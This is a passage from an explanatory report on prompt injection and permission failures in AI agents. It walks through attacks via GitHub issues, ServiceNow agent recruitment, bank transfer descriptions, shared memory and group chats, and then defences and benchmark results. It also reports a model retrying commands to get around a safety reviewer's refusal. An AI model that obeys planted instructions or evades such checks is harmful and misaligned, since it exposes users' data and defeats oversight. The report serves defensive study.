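Here the agent used the owner's authority, which covered every repository in the account. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise attributes the access to the agent working on the user's account and finds no bug in the server. Invariant Labs calls the problem a "critical vulnerability" in the official server, but the same article later says it is not a flaw in the server's code and that GitHub can't fix it alone. The second description seems more accurate, because the server did what the owner's token allowed and had no way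 to detect that a stranger's issue had prompted the request.

Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs. Its own product, which it promotes in the article, can limit an agent to one repository per session. This limit would have stopped the attack, but it would also stop a developer from using the agent to copy a fix from one repository to another.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would check tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and keys, and gave prompt injection as a reason. This helps protect credentials, but it would miss a salary or a plan to move abroad because neither looks like a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) described an optional "lockdown mode" for public repositories, which shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the code. For example, the tool for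 reading an issue returns an error if the issue's author lacks that permission. This would have blocked the stranger's issue, but it would also block genuine bug reports from the public, so a developer who wants the agent's help with those has to turn the mode off.

### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests. Its Now Assist product lets them run several AI agents that can find each other and share work. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had used this feature to make a harmless agent recruit a more powerful one.

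AppOmni set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records across many tables. The attacker, a user who could create tickets but not read other people's, wrote a ticket with instructions to copy the contents of a forbidden ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if the first couldn't do it. When the administrator asked for the new ticket to be categorised, the first agent recruited the second, which made the copy. The attacker then read the stolen text in their own ticket.

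ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records outside the organisation by email.

Both agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, which is ServiceNow's default. The usual remedy for a confused deputy, making the agent act with the user's permissions, was therefore already in place, but it didn't help because the user was an administrator. Both agents had permission to read the same data, but only the second had the tools to do so.

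Three default settings made the attack possible. The standard models supported agent discovery, and ServiceNow grouped agents in the same channel into one team and made newly published agents discoverable. AppOmni advises organisations to put agents with different duties in separate teams. If the ticket-sorting agent had been alone in its team, it could not have handed over the work. AppOmni also advises organisations to require a person to approve sensitive actions.

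ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. AppOmni largely agreed that it was a matter of configuration, and its researcher Aaron Costello told The Hacker News that it "isn't a bug in the AI". But many administrators don't know that these settings exist, so they can hardly be said to have chosen the defaults.

ServiceNow responded differently to another problem that Costello found in the same group of products. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone without an account could impersonate a user and do anything that user could do. ServiceNow assigned the flaw, which scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, the number CVE-2025-12420, and on 30 October 2025 it sent a fix to most of the systems it hosts. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists the flaw under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a label that would also fit a ticket-sorting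 agent running with an administrator's full rights.

The difference seems to be whether the sign-in worked. In the impersonation flaw, ServiceNow's software misidentified the user. In the agent attack, it identified the user correctly, but an attacker's text determined how the agent used that user's authority. An attacker could gain an administrator's powers either way, but only the impersonation flaw was patched.

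### What agent frameworks check

Developers often build agents with a framework, which supplies the code that passes the model's requests to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined whether three frameworks would catch an unauthorised request: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service.

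Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between two controls. A capability gate decides which tools an agent has, for instance whether it can issue refunds at all. Per-call authorization decides whether the agent may issue this refund, of this amount, to this account. He read specific versions of three frameworks' public source code to see what happens between the model's request and the tool's action. All three had capability gates, but none had per-call authorization by default.

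LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, and runs the tool. An attacker's account number has the same form as a legitimate one, so it passes the check. LlamaIndex works much the same way. Stripe's toolkit restricts which actions are available and what the API key can access, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

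To confirm this, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain tool for changing a simulated merchant's payout account, then supplied a fixed model output that named the attacker's account. LangChain made the change, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. Because the output was fixed, these tests don't measure how often a model would make such a request.

A separate experiment tested 27 models with injections that presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The attack success rate, here the share of trials in which the model attempted the action, averaged 60% for 12 cheaper models and 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely by model, from 100% for gpt-4o-mini to 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview. One author wrote the scenarios, which were all single-turn, and nothing left the test environment.

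A framework can't know which bank accounts belong to a merchant, so it would be unfair to call the missing check a bug. Mellafe Zuvic accepts that these products leave the decision to the developer. He tested no live service and reported no formal vulnerabilities. He objects that a developer who forgets the check gets no warning, and that the model's output is then enough to authorize moving money.

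Mellafe Zuvic's solution, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It permits a call only if the tool is on the operator's list, the restricted inputs have approved values, and any payment is below a ceiling. It can also require a key that prevents repeated payments. It refuses everything else, including calls that cause an error. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that was given the reasons for each refusal and revised its approach over 40 rounds. While building the test suite, he found that an earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because such a value is never greater than the ceiling.

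ScopeGate refused none of 10 legitimate requests, but 10 is too few to show how it would affect ordinary work. Approved values suit a merchant with one payout account, but less so North's payroll team, whose job includes entering bank details that nobody has approved before.

The same gap could let an injection cross the tenant boundary. If North's search tool lets the model fill in the tenant ID, an injection can make the model request South's tickets using South's ID, which is a valid value. The vendor can avoid this by taking the ID from the sign-in token and removing it from the tool's inputs.

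### A leak without an injection

On 1 May 2025 Asana, a maker of project-management software, released an MCP server that lets customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT to their projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to users at another. Asana told customers that the exposure did not result from "a hack or malicious activity" (quoted in UpGuard, 2025). Nobody had planted any text, and Asana had no sign that anyone had exploited the bug.

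SANS's *NewsBites*, a newsletter for security professionals, attributes the Asana incident to incomplete enforcement of access controls. Users could reach other customers' data, of the kinds they were allowed to see. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the incident affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. The data could have included project details, discussions and uploaded files.

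This incident fits Siu and colleagues' original condition better than the Supabase, GitHub or ServiceNow attacks do. A signed-in user had no permission to see another company's projects, but the server could access them and return them when the user asked an ordinary question. A model that resisted every injection would not have prevented this. The incident was also a real failure between tenants in a live product, whereas the other three were researchers' demonstrations that didn't cross between a vendor's customers.

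Asana took the server offline, fixed the code, and had it running again by 17 June. It could do this because the server violated an existing Asana rule. ServiceNow had no such rule for its agents, so its customers have to change the settings themselves.

Protections against prompt injection can have ordinary access-control bugs. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes one in GitHub's lockdown mode. When several people used the same server, it stored the first person's view of a repository and applied it to everyone else. The server could therefore treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to another user's agent.

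## Attacks through content, memory and conversations that users share

In the third attack at the helpdesk, a line in a shared help article made a payroll clerk's assistant enter the wrong bank account. The same kind of attack can use any text that one person writes and another person's assistant reads, including bank records, company documents, saved memories and group chats.

### A transfer of two cents

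bunq is an online bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe an attack that their security company, Blue41, demonstrated on it. The attacker sent a customer €0.02 and put instructions in the description of the transfer. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant read the description with the other records. It then showed the customer a fake request to log in again, which appeared to come from the bank.

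Unlike EchoLeak, which sent the victim's data to the attacker, this attack showed the victim a message from a stranger. The message could refer to the customer's real transactions, which a stranger's phishing email normally can't do. PromptArmor had made Slack AI show a phishing link in a similar way, but that attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. The bunq attacker only needed to be able to send the victim money. No permission check failed, because the payer was allowed to write a payment description and the customer was allowed to read it.

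bunq already had filters against prompt injection. They caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed one that looked like ordinary transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme suggest several remedies, such as restricting links in the assistant's answers and keeping the description out of the context window unless the question requires it. They report that bunq's fixes resolved the problem. Leaving out the description has a cost, though, since a customer who asks what a friend's payment was for needs the assistant to read it.

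### Documents in a shared index

A company's document index also mixes text from many authors. *ConfusedPilot* (2024), by RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, was an early demonstration of the danger in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker was an insider who could add a document to the company's shared storage. The document contained false business information and text that made Copilot prefer it to the genuine documents. Colleagues who asked Copilot about the subject could then get the false information.

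Arceo and Narsing's rule for safe retrieval would not stop this, because it checks whether the user may read a document, not who could write it. A company could let the assistant search only documents from vetted authors, but that would exclude much of the everyday material that makes the assistant useful. Resistance to injection wouldn't fully solve the problem either. A false sales figure contains no instruction, so a model that never followed instructions in documents could still repeat it.

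*ConfusedPilot* also showed that Copilot could still answer from a copy of a document after someone had deleted the original, because retrieval systems keep copies to speed up searches. A confidential document could therefore leak for a while after its owner deleted it, and a planted document would keep working for a while after an administrator deleted it.

### Instructions that stay in memory

Planted text can last much longer if the assistant saves it. Many assistants now have a memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the software searches when a new session begins or a related question comes up. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent can save an instruction from a web page or document as a rule or preference, then apply it in a later session when the original text is gone. An administrator who deletes the document also has to find and delete the memory.

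An attack of this kind has to get through several steps. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts it as successful only if the planted text stays in memory, a later session recalls it, it influences the agent, and the intended harm follows. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(recalled | stored) × P(influences | recalled) × P(harm | influences)

If an attack required four steps and each independently worked 80% of the time, only 41% of attempts would succeed. However, a stored note remains available in every later session, so it can fail many times and still eventually do harm.

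*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested the storage step on commercial assistants. Text in outside content made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save invented facts about the user, which could affect later conversations. Giving the model extra instructions worked inconsistently as a defence. Detectors trained on the models' internal activity were more promising. The best ones separated injected examples from normal ones with a score of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but detectors did worse when moved to a different model.

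A test that ends after one session can miss these attacks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents resisted most attacks within a single interaction but were still vulnerable across sessions. They were most vulnerable through reusable skills, which are saved procedures that an agent can apply to new tasks.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might follow it. A test limited to one session would count that refusal as a successful defence. Some agents deleted the planted text or wrote themselves a new security rule, while others moved the risky instruction to a more trusted part of their memory.

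An agent's vulnerability also depends on the design of its memory system. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which text can enter an agent's memory. It reports that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover these attacks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems with 155 multi-session cases. All five were susceptible, but the effects varied widely.

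### Memory that several users share

If each user has a separate memory, an attacker has to get text into the victim's own sessions, for instance through an email. A shared memory removes that step. *MemPoison* (2026) describes workplace assistants that save facts from a group's conversation in a shared store. Any member's messages can then affect the assistant's answers to everyone else. AI medical assistants create a similar risk when they summarise a patient's conversation with one clinician in a record that other clinicians will use.

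*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier memory attacks assumed unrealistic access. The attacker had to reach the memory store directly or use the victim's agent, which would require the victim's credentials. This objection applies well to personal assistants but less well to shared ones, where a malicious colleague already has an account. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary user of an agent with shared memory could redirect other users' requests in up to 90.7% of attempts, and that a filter on incoming messages caught at most 7.4% of the planted entries.

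Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *No Attacker Needed* that, even without an attacker, harmless information saved to shared memory for one user can make an agent's results worse for another. A preference such as "always round to the nearest thousand" might suit a sales team but make a colleague's payroll calculation wrong.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that labelling each entry with its owner didn't reliably stop agents from applying one user's preferences to another. Agents sometimes did this even though the experiment also reserved seven of ten places in the retrieved preferences for the current user, identified that user, and instructed the agents not to apply anyone else's preferences. The paper proposes retrieving preferences only from the current user's store, which still lets users share other kinds of experience, such as how to complete a task on a particular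 website.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one user received another user's memory entries because the system searched everyone's memories together. Giving each user a separate store should prevent this, as should checking who owns an entry before returning it. Both measures run in ordinary code before any entries reach the model, whereas a label in the context window is text that the model has to interpret.

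Separate stores don't protect a user whose own assistant reads a poisoned document. They do stop that user's poisoned memory from reaching everyone else.

### A hidden store between ChatGPT accounts

Users can also share storage without knowing it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports on a flaw that the security company Check Point disclosed in September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment that can't communicate directly with other accounts' containers. But all the containers could reach the same internal service for installing software. That service let a container attach text to an item, and any other account's container could read the text.

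The attacker left instructions in this hidden store. The victim then had to use a prompt or open a shared conversation from the attacker, with an instruction for ChatGPT to check the store during its next reply. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally while retrieving data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passing it to the attacker's session through the same store.

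This attack needed both an injection and an isolation bug. The bug alone would have let two cooperating accounts exchange notes, but neither could have used it to read a stranger's email. An injection could have made ChatGPT read the email, but without the bug the attacker would have needed another way to extract it. At Asana, by contrast, an access-control bug exposed customers' data without an injection. OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service, according to *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

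### Strangers in a group chat

An assistant in a group chat receives messages from people with different permissions and must consider who will see its replies. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested what happens when one member of the group is an attacker. The researchers ran OpenClaw, an agent program that can control a computer and its owner's accounts, on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance.

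The attacker had five goals: send out wallet files, turn off the firewall and security updates, run an unknown script, forward a summary of private emails, or transfer cryptocurrency. The researchers combined these goals with different locations and wordings for the planted text, which gave 169 workable cases. The 15 group-chat cases covered each goal once on each of the three chat services. An attack counted as successful only if the planted text influenced the agent and the attacker achieved the goal. A language model judged the records, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and changed settings.

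The table gives the attack success rate as the share of cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local documents (50) | Code repositories (4) | Public web posts (50) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |
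| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |

In the simplest attacks, those in group chats, the attacker mentioned the agent and asked for the harmful action, without the forged approvals or hidden text used in the email and document cases. The group-chat attacks still worked every time on every model. They made up 15 of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, and without them the attack success rate on that model would have been about 2%.

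Zhao and colleagues traced much of the problem to OpenClaw's code. Chat software gives each piece of text a role before passing it to the model. OpenClaw marked emails and documents as tool results, but it gave the role "user" to both the owner's messages and those of other group members, so the role didn't distinguish a stranger's request from the owner's. The attack worked even from an account that had never been paired with OpenClaw and couldn't message it privately, because the default setting let anyone in the group address the agent.

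The 100% figure therefore shows more about OpenClaw than about the five models. A better model might notice that a request is suspicious, but it can't reliably enforce the owner's authority if the software doesn't identify the owner. Zhao and colleagues call these attacks indirect injection, although the attacker messages the assistant directly, which is normally called direct injection. The sample is small, with 15 similar messages sent to one version of one program.

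Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a set of rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls in a separate set of ordinary tasks. They did not test the defence with the other four models. They had also written the rules with these attacks in mind, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would handle new ones.

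### Messages between agents

When one agent passes work to another, its message enters the second agent's context window and can carry an injection with it, as AppOmni showed with ServiceNow's agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites a 2024 simulation in which a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training, spread among up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs.

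El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how much private data agents pass to each other. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the system 29 private fields, of which the task needed only three. If V is the set of private fields and A is the set the task needs, a channel leaks when

∃ v ∈ V \ A : sim(v, content) > 0.72

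sim measures similarity in meaning, so both a paraphrase and an exact copy of a diagnosis count. In one healthcare workflow, the scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, even though the final answer was a harmless appointment confirmation.

The researchers ran the scenarios on five models, both with a single agent and with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. Across 4,979 usable pairs of runs, private data leaked in messages between agents in 68.8% of cases, in shared memory in 46.7%, and in final answers in 27.2%. In 41.7% of cases the final answer was clean but an internal channel was not, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed the leak. Single agents leaked more often in their final answers, at 43.2%, but delegating work added places where private data could collect.

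All five models, which date from 2024, leaked more often in messages between agents than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of messages and 3.3% of answers, while Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% of messages and 47.5% of answers.

A leak in this sense means that one agent received data it didn't need from another. This isn't necessarily a breach, since both agents may belong to the same company and serve the same user. It becomes a security problem if an attacker can influence the receiving agent or read the shared memory. For example, an injection in a web page that the receiving agent reads could expose a medical record that the agent didn't need for its task.

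AgentLeak is also weak evidence about injection. Half of its scenarios have no attacker, and leakage between agents was almost the same in those as in the rest. It was 69.3% with no attack, 70.6% with a weak attacker and 66.3% with a strong one. The paper also reports that attacks roughly double leakage, but the lower figure in that comparison comes from a separate, smaller test. The main results suggest that these agents overshared by default.

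Filtering final answers did not reduce internal leakage. In a separate test of defences, one filter reduced leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a prototype designed to remove unneeded private fields from messages and memory. It cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data it removed.

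## The case for training models to resist injection

The AgentLeak prototype made some tasks fail by removing data that the agents needed. Companies that build large language models raise a similar objection to many restrictions on assistants. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes access to web pages, connected apps and local files as necessary for real-world tasks, although this access also gives attackers more places to plant text. An assistant that may not read strangers' emails can't answer them, so these companies want a model that reads the emails without obeying instructions planted in them.

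They also argue that nobody can write rules in advance for every task. GitHub's lockdown mode, for instance, blocks genuine bug reports along with attacks. Telling a legitimate request to change bank details from an attack requires understanding what the clerk asked for and whether the ticket's author should be asking for the change, and on this view only the model can do that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes training on worked examples, including injection attempts, to develop "judgment that generalizes to new situations".

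The obvious objection is that the model has to judge the same text an attacker is using to manipulate it, whereas a database rule applies however the text is worded. OpenAI says it will continue to use layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside training. It disagrees with the other camps mostly about how much a product can safely leave to the model.

### Ranking instructions and marking text

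In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed ranking the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then anything that arrives from a web page or tool. They trained an existing model further on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions were compatible. For example, the researchers split a request for a twenty-line poem in Spanish into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

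For web pages and tool results, they treated every instruction as a conflict. That rule is simple but too strict when the payroll clerk asks the assistant to do what a ticket requests. OpenAI's current definition of an indirect attack is narrower, covering malicious instructions that try to redirect an agent "beyond the user's request", so the assistant can still follow the ticket as the clerk asked.

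The hierarchy ranks the channels through which text arrives, so it depends on software to label them correctly. OpenClaw gave strangers in a group chat the same role as the owner, so even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could have obeyed a stranger. The ranking also doesn't distinguish a receptionist from a payroll clerk, since both are users.

Microsoft's spotlighting method marks untrusted text without changing the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) described three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The program can put markers around the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode all of it in base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols. The developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything marked. An attacker who learns the markers can fake the end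 of the untrusted passage, which is harder when the marking runs throughout the text. In the researchers' tests, spotlighting cut the share of attacks that succeeded from over 50% to below 2%. The encoded version suited only the stronger models, because weaker ones had trouble reading it.

Spotlighting is easy to add because it needs no training, but it works only if the model follows the marks. Supabase's warnings around query results had the same weakness.

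### Fine-tuning on separate instructions and data

StruQ and SecAlign, also from 2024, combined marking with training. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues reserved special markers for the instruction and the data. A program deletes any copies of them from the data, so an attacker can't forge them. The researchers fine-tuned models to ignore extra instructions placed in the data of some training examples. This comes close to the separate fields that Willison hoped for in 2022, but the model learns the separation in training, and its architecture doesn't guarantee it.

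*SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, gave the model a bad answer to avoid as well as a good one to imitate. For each input x containing an injection, the training data has an answer y⁺ that does the user's task and an answer y⁻ that obeys the injection. Training minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy from before training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the differences between the two models count. The loss falls as training makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. Researchers can produce such pairs automatically by pasting the instruction from one example into the data of another. *SecAlign* reported attack success rates below 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those in its training data. In 2025, researchers at Meta applied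 the method to larger open models.

Both methods start from injections the researchers already know how to write. Real attackers can look for others, so the large developers started using models to search for new attacks.

### Training against an attacking model

An attacking model rewarded only for success may settle on one trick and repeat it. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addressed this by using a language model to generate many different goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. The resulting injections were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods and still worked.

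By December 2025, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to find attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. In July 2026, OpenAI announced an attacking model called GPT-Red. OpenAI has used attacks from precursors of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.3.

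OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models in simulated scenarios. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red can control, such as the body of an email or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack. GPT-Red sends an attack, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still complete the original task. Without the second condition, a defender could earn the reward by refusing everything, which would make it useless. All the models learn at the same time, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve. OpenAI then used the trained GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

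GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of indirect-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios were a copy of an existing set that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents. It also made the agent cancel another customer's order, which is a small example of one customer's text changing another customer's data.

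An early version of GPT-Red discovered a family of attacks called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability with images. Models trained on its attacks have presumably had less training against these two kinds, both of which attackers can use.

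### Classifiers and false alarms

Developers can also put a separate classifier beside the model. An input classifier scans emails, web pages and tool results for injections before the assistant acts on them. An action classifier checks what the assistant is about to do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an action check called Auto-review. Before the agent runs certain commands outside its sandbox (a restricted area for running code), a second model judges whether they are safe and can block them.

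A developer can update a classifier without retraining the assistant, and an attacker has to fool both. But the EchoLeak email and the bunq payment description both got past classifiers, because neither was worded like an attack. The assistant also has to accept the classifier's decision. In an OpenAI test with no attacker, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an Auto-review refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

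The share of attacks a classifier catches means little without its false-alarm rate, because a classifier that flagged every email would catch every attack. Even a low false-alarm rate can cause a lot of trouble when attacks are rare. If a share a of emails contain injections, and the classifier flags a share c of those and a share f of ordinary emails, the probability that a flagged email is really an attack is

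P(attack | flag) = ca / (ca + f(1 − a))

Suppose North's helpdesk receives 100,000 emails a month and ten contain injections. A classifier that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten would be real. If the classifier blocks what it flags, about a thousand people don't get an answer from the assistant. If staff check the flagged emails instead, they will soon learn that nearly every alarm is false and may stop looking carefully. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

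Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same trade-off for a different kind of classifier, which detects cybersecurity misuse. It says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign requests "out of an abundance of caution". They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Training can also cause false alarms if a model learns to ignore legitimate instructions in documents. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this with tasks designed to reveal excessive refusals and found normal capabilities unaffected, but its announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate. For a helpdesk, that rate would be almost as useful as the attack success rate.

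### What the developers have measured

OpenAI's main test measures how often a model resists GPT-Red's indirect attacks. Resistance rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The failure rate fell about eighteen-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In the test of direct attacks, Astra resisted 99.99%. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models all score too high on them to be told apart.

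A product built on a different model from the same family may not get this protection. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) implies a 2.87% failure rate for GPT-6 Sol, nearly fourteen times Astra's. Greater capability doesn't guarantee better resistance either. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists indirect failure rates of 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, both slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Sol scored higher on OpenAI's health benchmarks.

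Another OpenAI test closely resembles the attacks on shared content. An agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board, where planted posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none.

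Anthropic's published results for its browser extension separate the model's own resistance from the effect of added safeguards. For each model, the table gives the share of all encountered attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
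| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Here the improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with them did much better than Opus 4.5 without them. The original safeguards hardly helped Opus 4.5, so it isn't enough for a vendor to say it has safeguards.

Later models improved, though not steadily. VentureBeat reported a hijack rate of 31% for Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards, in a harder test where professional attackers worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic says Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resistance to injection.

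A model that resists instructions planted by a third party won't necessarily resist a malicious user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

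Not every kind of resistance improves with each release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the new models worse at resisting jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Jailbreaks usually come from the user, so this isn't evidence that indirect injection became easier, but it does mean a vendor can't assume a new model is at least as resistant as the old one.

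### What the averages measure

OpenAI's 99.79% is an average over individual queries to the defending model. If an attacker sent 1,000 queries across ten scenarios and two succeeded, the score would be 99.8% whether both successes came in the same scenario or in different ones. As TechRepublic notes of the GPT-5.6 figures, such percentages don't give the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on who attacks, how often they try and what the assistant can reach.

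The score also depends on the attacker. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type and tested it with GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI says the test environments for GPT-5.6 were held out from training, which guards against memorised scenarios but does not show how the model handles an attacker with a different style. For its separate jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, but it mentions no such precaution for the injection test. Outside tests with different attackers and repeated attempts produce higher attack success rates.

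A low average failure rate can hide a type of attack that succeeds more often, and an attacker who knows about that type will use it every time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but for Fake Chain-of-Thought attacks OpenAI reports only that the failure rate is below 10%.

A model that never fails in testing may still fail in use. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations it will meet, its true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, and the next attacker may try something that no tester did.

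Repetition matters most for a shared product, because anyone who can email a helpdesk can email it again. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Over 100 attempts, this formula gives a 98% chance of at least one success at GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate and 19% at Astra's. But attempts are not really independent. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 as it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. The formula would predict near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Attacks probably succeeded almost at once in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others. North can't tell from the average which kind of scenario its helpdesk would be.

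## The case for enforcing permissions outside the model

North has no good way to learn how often a determined outsider could fool its assistant. Engineers who want to enforce permissions outside the model try to make that rate matter less. They assume that the attacker controls the model completely, and they build the surrounding software so that even then the model can reach only what the requester is allowed to reach.

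Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, state the goal formally. They let the attacker choose every tool call and every value in it. For any sequence of calls σ in the session of a user p, the software must still ensure that

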